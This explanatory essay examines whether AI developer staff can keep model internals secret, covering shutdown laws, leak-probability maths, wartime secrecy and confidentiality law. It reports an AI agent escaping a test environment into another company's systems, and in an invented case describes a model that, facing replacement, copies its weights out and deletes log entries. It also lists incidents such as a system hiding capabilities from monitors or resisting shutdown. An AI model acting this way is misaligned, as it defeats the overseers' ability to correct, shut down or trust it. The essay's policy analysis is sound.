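# Can an AI developer's staff be trusted to keep a system's internals secret?

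## What are the internals, and who might want to shut the system down?

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models. These programs learn from enormous collections of text, code and images, and can then answer questions, write software or, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Most of them sell access to a model but keep it on computers they own or rent. The customer sends a request and receives an answer, but sees very little of what happens in between.

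A system's internals are everything about it that the company has not published, including what happens between its input and its output. Insiders (anyone with authorised access, including executives and contractors) work with them every day. The company wants insiders to keep quiet, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. But some of what they know would also matter to an official or a judge who has to decide whether the system should run at all. Trusting staff therefore means relying on them both to keep the internals from people who should not know them and to be candid with people who should.

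### What there is to keep secret

| Internals | Who usually holds them | What an outsider could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves | Engineers and researchers with access to the company's servers | Run the model without the company's restrictions, retrain it, and keep running it after the company has switched its own copy off |
| Code for training and running the model | Engineering teams | Look for security holes, repeat the training process, find the monitoring and shutdown machinery |
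| Training data and methods, including algorithmic insights (ideas for building a better model) | Research teams, partly in their heads | Build a comparable model for less money, or support a copyright claim |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message | Product and safety staff | Copy the product, look for ways around its rules, or check whether the instructions favour somebody |
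| Test results | Safety teams, managers, sometimes outside evaluators | Argue that the model is too dangerous to run, or learn which attacks work on it |
| Incident records and telemetry (automatic logs of what a model did) | Security and operations staff, lawyers | Prove that something went wrong, or find out what the company failed to notice |

How easily internals can leak depends a good deal on their size. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and copying that much data takes time and may leave traces on the network. An algorithmic insight can fit in a paragraph, and a damning test result can fit in a sentence that someone could repeat in conversation.

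A thief or competitor mostly wants weights, code and methods, while somebody who wants the system shut down has more use for test results and incident records. Stealing the weights would make a shutdown harder, because an order to the developer would not affect a copy on someone else's machines.

### Regulators

European regulators already have the legal power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The providers' duties had taken effect a year earlier. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission may also interview a company's staff during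 an investigation and cut the company off from the EU market (AP, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

The Commission sought information about the internals almost at once. On 29 August its AI Office issued its first binding requests for information. One set concerned security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market; another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a provider risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers do not suffice. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a threat that Cornelißen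 (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls new in connection with actual incidents. By 24 November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A withdrawal would close the European market to a model, but it would not obviously stop the developer from using the model in its own American offices.

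The United States has no comparable statute, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by blocking both models for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration gave no public explanation. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the suspension began on 12 June, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

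A purpose-built power is on offer in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would cover systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, where the operator offers the system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to keep the technical means to stop the model from responding, cut off users and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The definition takes in:

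- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment, by the system, of a capability or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, for example where the system pursues a goal nobody intended or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and telemetry, and confirm that it has done so. Officials then verify this by audit, inspection or forensic review. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though the order stays in force meanwhile, and can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days.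 A company that defies the order faces penalties of up to $20 million a day. The department could also subpoena documents and take testimony under oath.

Under this scheme, officials could not shut a system down themselves. Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The developer's staff would notice the incident, report it and carry out the order, and officials would check the work largely from logs that staff had kept.

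The bill also has a gap, because it excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, running on two of the company's models, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover this breach, since it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill's text has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may be why it fits the case poorly.

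Opponents such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, have a different complaint. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government would be very unlikely to use such a power quickly enough to matter, and that companies might treat the federal standard as a ceiling and stop competing on safety. His point about speed seems right for a fast cyberattack, but much less so for a model that stays in use for months after a bad incident. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended in early January.

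### The leaked draft on stop orders

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been passing privately to congressional offices. The company confirmed that it was circulating the draft. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could halt a model independently. Outside evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

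Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists further limits. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case explaining how and when the model could cause catastrophe, and show that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not have to defer to the department. An order would lapse after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Another clause seems meant to take away the states' power to halt a model, but a drafting error leaves it unconnected to the part that would give it effect.

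Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than anything other leading developers had proposed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes him alongside much angrier readers in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock thought the draft's emergency powers were weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from the summer. He also offered a motive for limiting them that a safety-minded person could share: a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a broad shutdown power. Anthropic had some reason to worry about that after the events of June.

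Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied for the company, and Mowshowitz prints his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that Anthropic wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and that the damage thresholds came straight from California law. He noted that the draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, which even Mowshowitz counts as a big improvement. He promised to clarify the language on state powers, reconsider the thresholds, and propose ways to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. On 5 November the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), still described the text as an early, private draft. By 1 December the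 FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was reworking that bill and might go ahead without her Republican partner, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The two American schemes would require different internals. A Kill Switch order responds to an incident that has already occurred, so it would rely on incident records. An order under Anthropic's draft concerns a catastrophe that has not happened yet, so the department would need test results and an expert account of what the model might do next. Very few people outside the company could supply that. The higher the standard of proof, the more the mechanism depends on what insiders, or an evaluator whom the developer pays, are willing to disclose.

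### Litigants and rival states

Opponents can also go to court. On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on a California statute against unfair business practices and asks a judge to bar the five developers from developing more advanced models. The plaintiffs allege that the companies know they have no reliable method of controlling their systems. Their opening evidence is all public: press reports of incidents, remarks by chief executives, and a passage from Anthropic's filing for its share offering. If the case survives the early motions, the plaintiffs could obtain test results and incident records through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents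 and answer questions under oath.

State governments began suing before the non-profits did. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to forbid the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that this motion was still pending when the non-profits filed. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking, among other things, an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models share human values. Filing these lawsuits and motions does not by itself stop the companies from developing models.

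A rival state could try to shut the system down without going to court. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could dominate them. It calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The methods it describes include spying, covert tampering, cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. Training code, server layouts and schedules would all help a saboteur, and so would a bribed or blackmailed insider. This is a strategic argument, not a record of past events. If it is right, secrecy could also provoke an attack, because a rival that cannot see how far a project has got may assume the worst and strike early.

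### Staff who want a slower pace

Some of the people who might want a system slowed or stopped already work for the developers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that more than 1,000 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released on 28 July 2026. The signatories, whose number passed 1,100, wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which is a much milder request than a shutdown.

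They also revealed no internals. Staff can sign a letter, object in a meeting or resign without disclosing anything confidential. Wiblin thinks such pressure works because companies fear losing people who are hard to replace. But a letter like that cannot give an official the particular log or test result that would justify an order.

### Two failures of trust

Staff can reveal what should stay secret, as when an engineer takes weights or methods to a competitor, or conceal what overseers should know, for instance by leaving a bad result out of a reply to the Commission. The remedies for one failure can make the other worse. For example, a company that frightens its employees into total silence will have fewer leaks, but its employees will probably also be less candid.

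In an invented case, Ines tests models at a developer called Halden. Nine days before a release, she runs 200 trials in which the model learns that its operators are about to replace it. In six of them it tries to copy its weights to an outside server, and in four of those it also deletes the log entries that would have shown the attempt. Her manager thinks a fault in the test setup caused the result, and he may be right. Halden releases the model on schedule and leaves the six trials out of its public safety report.

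Ines has signed a confidentiality agreement that covers test results. Suppose she sends her table to the EU's AI Office through the whistleblower tool that the Commission launched in the summer. Under the agreement's wording, she has disclosed confidential information without permission, and Halden can call that a breach, though whether it could enforce the agreement against her depends on whistleblower law. Officials would also learn from the table which logs to ask for, and would have a reason to examine the model before many more people depend on it. If she says nothing, she keeps her promise to her employer, and the officials continue to rely on an incomplete safety report.

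The effect of disclosing the table depends largely on who receives it and what else is in the file. If she sent it to a competitor, she would commit the same breach and the public would benefit very little. If she posted it online with the exact prompts, she would warn the public but also show attackers how to provoke the behaviour. Giving it to a regulator that can keep it secret would reduce the problem somewhat, and the Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' submissions from freedom-of-information requests. But the bill would not require Halden to submit anything here, because the six attempts took place in a structured test. Whether officials learn of the attempts would depend on Ines, her manager, or whoever edited the safety report, all of whom know about them.

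## How long can a group of a given size keep a secret?

The more people know a secret, the sooner one of them is likely to disclose it. A short formula puts numbers on this. Suppose N people know something, and each has the same small chance p of disclosing it in any one year, whatever the others do. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. All N of them stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt), which for small p is very close to exp(−pNt), where exp is the exponential function. The chance that somebody has talked by then is whatever remains:

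chance of exposure within t years = 1 − exp(−pNt)

Here are three cases over five years.

| Yearly chance per person (p) | People who know (N) | Chance of exposure within five years | Time until exposure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 | 1,000 | about 2% | 173 years |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 99% | 8 months |
| 0.001 | 50 | about 22% | 14 years |

Only the product of the three quantities matters, so halving the group doubles the time it can expect to keep the secret. If some people are more discreet than others, their individual chances of talking add up, so one person with a one-in-five chance adds about as much risk as 200 colleagues with a one-in-a-thousand chance each.

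The first two rows describe groups of the same size, but the secret is nearly safe in one and almost certain to be exposed in the other. The whole difference comes from p, which nobody can look up.

### Grimes's estimate

The best-known attempt to measure p came out of an argument about conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Could so many people have kept quiet? Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that conspirators mostly try to hide what they are doing, that each may leak independently of the rest, and that one leak from any of them ends the conspiracy. For a group of constant size his formula is

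L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the chance of exposure within t years, and φ is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. The simple formula uses pN, the expected number of leaks per year, where Grimes uses φ. The two are nearly equal for a thousand people and a very small p, but they differ for huge groups because φ, unlike pN, can never exceed 1. Grimes's formula therefore never gives more than about a 63% chance of exposure in the first year, and it needs about three years to reach 95% even if a billion people know the secret. This limit is odd, but it makes the formula underestimate the chance of exposure, not overestimate it.

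He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for p.

| Case | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Resulting p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000, the agency's whole staff | 6 | 0.0000041 |
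| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated to observe it | 6,700, a recent count of Public Health Service officers | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500, a recent count of forensic staff | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes deliberately used high estimates of how many people shared each secret. Higher counts make each person appear less likely to leak, so he treated the resulting leak rates as lower bounds and used the lowest for his main results. Even at that rate, a faked moon landing that needed all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A cancer cure hidden by 714,000 drug-company employees would have reached the same chance in 3.2 years, and a climate hoax among about 29,000 climate scientists in 27 years. To keep the risk of exposure under 5%, a group could have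 at most 2,521 members for a secret lasting five years, or 125 for one lasting a century.

In his abstract, he goes further and concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". That doesn't follow from his lowest p, at which his formula gives a group of 1,000 about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. His conclusion holds only if a 5% risk counts as failure, or if p is as high as in the FBI case, where the group reaches an even chance after about three years. So the paper gives decent support to the view that hundreds of thousands of people can't share a damaging secret for long. For a group of a thousand, which is much closer to the scale of an AI developer, the estimated time to an even chance of exposure ranges from about 3 to 170 years.

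### The correction

Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as their members die or drop out, but he made a clear mathematical mistake. He treated the group's size at the end of the period as its size throughout. As a result, his graphs showed the chance that the secret had come out rising to a peak and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life.

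Grimes conceded the point within hours. His *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk year by year, using the number of people who hold the secret in each year. His main results still held because they had assumed a group of constant size. For a single event whose participants are not replaced, the corrected formula gives a risk of exposure above 5% within ten years if about 1,328 people are involved. The correction matters more for a company than it did for the moon landings, because a company's staff changes all the time.

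### Why the estimate is so uncertain

Three cases are very few, and the headcounts in them are guesses. The science writer Martin Robbins, one of the first to spot the mathematical error, makes this complaint in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017), pointing out that hundreds of people, or even tens, might have known about PRISM. If 300 people knew, p is a hundred times higher, and the five-year risk for a group of 1,000 rises from 2% to about 87%. Chris Bauch, who handled the paper for the journal, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. This is a fair defence of publishing the paper, but it doesn't help much with choosing a value of p.

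The selection of cases pushes the estimate of p the other way, upward, because all three secrets came out and secrets that are still safe cannot appear in any sample. Drawing on earlier work by David Coady and M Dentith, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the fullest critique of Grimes's paper, that nobody can say what share of conspiracies fails without knowing how many survive. Grimes acknowledged that using exposed cases might make p too high, but thought his inflated headcounts more than made up for it. He may be right, but nobody has measured either error, so his lowest p isn't a secure lower bound.

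Dentith and Hagen also object to treating an institution's entire staff as people who know. Most employees of a large agency don't know what other departments are doing. But Dentith notes that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, Frederic Whitehurst at the FBI and Peter Buxtun in the Tuskegee case each came across something in their work and objected to it. N should therefore include both the people who know and those well placed to find out, though the second group is hard to count.

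People who reveal a secret may also not be believed. Snowden exposed PRISM in 2013 with documents, but Hagen lists several people who had tried earlier. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information, with little effect. In the Tuskegee case, a group that included Public Health Service employees sent an editorial to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing came of it. Hagen also cites alleged confessions to a part in the Kennedy assassination, but these are weaker examples, as he partly concedes, since people may have ignored them because they were false. The NSA cases still show that Grimes's p combines how often people talk with how often an audience believes them and acts.

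Hagen's claim to have disproved the whole analysis is less convincing. The Tuskegee study began in 1932, but Grimes counted only from 1947, on the ground that the study became unethical once doctors knew that penicillin cured syphilis. Hagen rightly objects that officials had deceived the men from the start, so the secret lasted 40 years. He concludes that, given this precedent, no mathematics could rule out a secret of similar size and length. But Grimes's formula gives 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years, so it doesn't rule one out. Counting the full 40 years would lower the Tuskegee estimate of p by a little over a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty about who knew.

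The remaining assumption is that people leak independently of one another, which is probably false in most workplaces. Grimes's follow-up on the pandemic, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes leaking as "memoryless", so that the risk in one year does not depend on what happened the year before. Real disclosures can come in clusters, because a scandal or a round of dismissals may upset many people at once, and one person who speaks up may encourage others. Clustering can make a secret safer than the formula suggests. If half of all companies had perfectly loyal staff and the other half had staff with a p of 0.002, the average would be 0.001, and the formula would give a 99% chance of exposure for 1,000 people over five years. But almost all the companies in the second group would be exposed and none in the first, so the true chance for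 a company picked at random would be about 50%.

### Two wartime secrets

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, are the obvious large secrets to test the formula on. People know of both because the secrets lasted, so this sample is biased towards secrets that were kept, just as Grimes's is biased towards secrets that were exposed.

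| | Manhattan Project | Bletchley Park |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 125,310 employees at the peak, perhaps 485,000 over the war | about 9,000 |
| Hidden from the public | about three years, until August 1945 | until the mid-1970s, about thirty years after the war |
| Hidden from the wartime enemy | yes, apart from rumours | yes |
| Hidden from the Soviet Union | no | no |

The personnel figures for the bomb project come from the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), which draws on a once-secret report on hiring. The total number of workers was much larger than the peak number because workers kept leaving. At the Hanford site in Washington state, a fifth of the construction workforce left in an average month.

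With Grimes's lowest p and the peak workforce for all three years, his formula gives the project a 70% chance of public exposure. Using the peak overstates the number of workers, since the workforce reached it only in 1944. For 9,000 people at Bletchley over thirty years, the formula gives about 66%, or a little less after allowing for deaths. Neither secret came out in that time, which is not very surprising if each had roughly a one-in-three chance of surviving. The FBI value of p fits much worse, since at that rate one would expect over 60 exposures from Bletchley alone.

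These calculations again count everybody as knowing the secret, but hardly anybody on the bomb project did. Its managers relied on compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information their work required. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* on why people joined, only officials and top scientists understood what the project was for. Bill Wilcox, who worked at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be working on and learned only that it was secret. If 1,000 people understood the purpose (an invented figure), the formula's 70% falls to about 1%. Bletchley also divided its work between sections. Hut 6 broke German army and air force messages, and Hut 3 translated and interpreted them.

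Plenty of people did talk. The official history of the bomb project, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), counts more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaked information from September 1943 onwards. For a workforce of around 100,000, that is very roughly half a percent to one percent per worker per year, more than a thousand times Grimes's lowest p. Not all of these leaks came from employees, and most seem to have been accidents. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the American South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235, and investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Information got out hundreds of times a year without exposing the secret because the people who received it, like those congregations, could not tell what it meant.

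Soviet intelligence learned in September 1941 that Britain and the United States were discussing a bomb, almost a year before the army set up the Manhattan Project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history. The source was probably John Cairncross, a British official who later passed decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union from Bletchley Park. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass gave information to the Soviets. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) adds a fourth Los Alamos spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019.

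Four known spies allow a crude estimate of a different p. Wellerstein's chart shows at most a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos and its related sites. Four spies among about 2,000 people, over a little more than two years, is just under one per thousand people per year, or some 200 times Grimes's lowest value. The true rate may be higher, because historians have never identified several of the project's spies. The estimate also comes from a time when many physicists had communist sympathies. Most of the spies volunteered, and acted from conviction, not for money. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did not know about each other's spying, as independence requires, but they shared a motive.

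OSTI estimates that spying on the Manhattan Project brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The project's security staff had little idea of this. They removed suspected informants at Berkeley and Chicago, but they caught no spies at Los Alamos, even though they monitored phone lines and read mail (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). In 1944 the project's internal history still claimed that prompt action had kept any substantial information from getting out (Aftergood 2014). An organisation that estimates its leak rate from the leakers it has caught will probably greatly underestimate it.

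How long these groups kept their secret depends on whom they were keeping it from. The American public knew nothing about the bomb, Germany and Japan picked up rumours, and few aspects of the project stayed hidden from Moscow for long. The project's managers told Congress as little as they could, and Soviet intelligence must have known far more about the bomb's design than most of the legislators who funded it. Secrecy of this kind works quite well against overseers even though it fails against determined spies.

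### What carries over to an AI company

Nobody has published a leak rate for AI developers that could go into the formula, so every rate in the rest of this section is an illustration.

A developer's rivals are more like Soviet intelligence than like a congregation in the South. Researchers at competing companies have similar training, read the same papers and often know each other socially. If one of them mentions over dinner that a method worked, the other may see its value at once. So a much larger share of loose talk would do damage than it did on the bomb project. A developer also gives its competitors a clue if it abruptly stops publishing on a promising topic. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American publications on nuclear fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

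Staff also move between AI companies often, and they still know the secret after they leave. The N in the formula therefore counts everyone who has ever learned it, including former staff. Suppose 1,000 employees know a training method, a fifth of them leave each year, and their replacements learn it too. After five years, 2,000 people know it. If p is 0.0001, the chance of exposure over that time is 53% when the risk is added up year by year, as Grimes's correction requires, compared with 39% for a constant group of 1,000. The real effect of turnover could well be larger, since a leaver's new employer may have a use for the knowledge. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford didn't create this risk, because they never knew what they were building.

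The motives for secrecy also differ. The official history of the bomb project justified secrecy largely by appealing to patriotism and loyalty to soldiers in the field, with legal threats in the background. An AI company can appeal to loyalty and to its employees' financial interest in its success, but some of those employees also want the option of slowing the technology down, as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter showed. An employee who would never help a competitor might be willing to talk to a regulator, so it makes more sense to use a separate p for each audience than to assume one general level of discretion.

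But a group that hides something from overseers may be very small. In the invented Halden case, three people knew about the model's attempts to copy itself. (Even fewer might need to know at a company that gave the testing to AI systems.) Suppose each of the three has a 10% chance per year of telling an official, which is a hundred times the rate in the table's second row. The chance that an official hears about it is about 78% over five years, but under 1% over the nine days before the release. Coady points out that many conspiracies need to last only until the plan has succeeded, and a secret like this has mostly served its purpose once the model is on sale. At this rate, the chance of disclosure passes 50% only after the public has been using the model for more than two years.

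## What does an oath or a confidentiality agreement bind staff to?

Companies have employees promise secrecy to lower the chance that any one of them talks. The form of the promise affects what employees may still say and what happens if they say too much. An oath sounds more serious than a clause in an employment contract, but usually the company can enforce only the clause in court.

### Five kinds of obligation

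An oath of secrecy is a solemn personal promise not to reveal information. A confidentiality agreement is a contract that forbids disclosing an employer's non-public information. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract that forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism is based only on public facts. Trade-secret law applies even to people who have signed nothing. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Government secrecy obligations cover people the state has cleared to see classified information, so they bind an AI developer's staff only if those staff do classified work.

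In outline, the position in the United States is as follows.

| Obligation | Who can enforce it | Penalty for breaking it | What it cannot forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oath of secrecy | Nobody, unless a law or contract backs it | Guilt, lost trust, perhaps dismissal | Anything, as far as the law goes |
| Confidentiality agreement | The company, in a civil court | Dismissal, damages, a court order to stop | Truthful testimony under subpoena and, generally, reporting a crime to the authorities |
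| Non-disparagement agreement | The company, in a civil court | Damages, or loss of whatever the company gave for the promise | The same things |
| Trade-secret law | The company in a civil court, or federal prosecutors | Damages, a court order, up to ten years in prison | Some confidential reports to officials and lawyers; use of an employee's general skills |
| Government secrecy obligation | The government | Loss of security clearance, dismissal, up to ten years in prison per count under the Espionage Act | Reporting wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress through authorised channels |

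A document can fall under several of these at once, but confidentiality agreements usually cover more than trade-secret law does. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, who used to work at OpenAI, counts information about how a system works as a trade secret if another organisation could use it to replicate the system, putting the company at a competitive disadvantage. He counts anything non-public as confidential, including internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. A new training method is both. In the invented Halden case, Ines's table of 200 trials is clearly confidential, but a rival could not build much with it, so Halden might struggle to call it a trade secret, and her main legal worry would be the contract.

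British law limits such contracts more directly, because a term has no effect if it would stop a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblower law protects. Disclosures to a newspaper rarely qualify for that protection. Linklaters' *Blowing the whistle to the media* describes them as a last resort, protected only if the worker, among other things, reasonably believes the information is substantially true and does not act for personal gain.

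### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave American companies a federal right to sue over stolen trade secrets, but it also protected some people who disclose them. Under section 1833 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2018), nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A separate provision protects people who disclose trade secrets in court filings, as long as the filing is under seal.

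Before 2016, the exception covered a report only if the government body that received it had lawful authority over the suspected violation. An amendment from Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, removed that condition, so employees no longer have to work out which agency has jurisdiction before they can safely talk to one.

Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs trade secrets or confidential information, or refer there to a company policy on reporting suspected violations. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, a company that does neither can still sue the employee but cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees. Contractors and consultants have the same protection as employees. The immunity does not allow anyone to break into files they had no permission to open.

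If Halden were an American company, this immunity would give Ines only limited help. She couldn't rely on it for a report to the EU's AI Office, whose staff are not federal, state or local officials. If she went to an American agency instead, she would need to suspect a violation of law. A model that tries to copy itself during a test doesn't obviously break any law, so she would probably have to argue that Halden's safety report was unlawfully misleading. The immunity applies to liability under trade-secret law and doesn't mention breach of contract. A court might well refuse to enforce a contract against somebody who reported a crime in good faith, but Ines would be relying on the judge's view of public policy, not on the words of the statute.

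### When does a promise of secrecy stop binding?

An employee who is legally free to talk may still owe the employer silence, and one whose contract demands silence may owe the public a warning. The philosopher Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1983) treats secrecy as neither good nor bad in itself. "Secrecy both protects and thwarts moral perception, reasoning, and choice," she writes, in a passage that Kirkus Reviews quotes. Lee, in *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*, sets out her reasons for keeping confidences:

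- People need control over personal information to protect their privacy and avoid danger.
- Sharing secrets is part of what makes personal relationships valuable.
- A pledge of silence creates an obligation, because whoever gives it hands over some of their own freedom of action.
- Professional confidentiality is useful to individuals and to society, which gives it more weight than ordinary loyalty.

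The arguments from privacy and personal relationships give little support to secrecy at an AI company, which has neither. The argument from usefulness supports keeping weights from thieves and attack methods from criminals, but gives much weaker support to hiding a danger from the people it threatens. Bok was also wary of how readily occupations adopt the language of professional secrecy. In *The Limits of Confidentiality* (1983) she observes that accountants, bankers and social workers had begun to claim a duty traditionally associated with doctors, lawyers and priests, partly to support their claim to professional status.

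Secrecy therefore depends mostly on the promise itself. In the traditional religious view given by Catholic Answers, no promise, however solemn, can bind a person to a course of action they have discerned to be wrong, and a witness must answer a court's lawful questions truthfully. Secular ethicists often reach a similar result by treating confidentiality as a "prima facie" duty, one that holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. The Minnesota State textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits* takes this approach and considers whether a threat is credible, clear, serious and imminent.

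The obvious objection is that a promise isn't worth much if it lapses whenever the person who made it comes to disapprove. The business ethicist Richard De George answers this with a list of conditions, which Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions* quotes in full. Engineers and other employees of large corporations may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
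2. they have told their superiors;
3. they have got no satisfaction and have exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors.

De George thinks they have a duty to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer;
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The last condition is demanding, since hardly anyone can show in advance that a disclosure will work. One reason for such a strict condition is that whistleblowers often suffer badly over a danger they did not create. Santa Clara University's engineering-ethics case study argues that the condition is too conservative for the worst cases. If a nuclear power plant is almost certain to melt down, it argues, an engineer should risk their job for even a chance of preventing the disaster.

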